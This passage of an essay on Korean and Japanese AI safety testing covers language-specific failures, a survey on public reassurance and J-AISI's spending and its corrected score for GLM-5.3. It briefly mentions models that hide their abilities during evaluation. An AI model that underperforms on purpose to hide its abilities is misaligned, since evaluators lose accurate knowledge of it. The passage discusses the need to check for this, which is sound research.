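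English-language researchers could learn from the attention both countries pay to ordinary use. Korean and Japanese testers have found failures that English tests would miss, and some of these show how well safety training generalises. Tanibe also points out that the public's peace of mind does not always match technical safety. People in that survey who imagined AI as something that follows rules were more concerned about unforeseen risks, so a developer that tries to reassure users by stressing how strictly its model obeys its rules might make some of them more nervous.

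Adding up every budget with "AI safety" in its name would overstate how much Japan spends on preventing loss of control, because most of J-AISI's work concerns other things. Its work is still relevant to alignment research, since researchers who worry about models that hide their abilities will need the kind of checking that led J-AISI to correct its first score for GLM-5.3.
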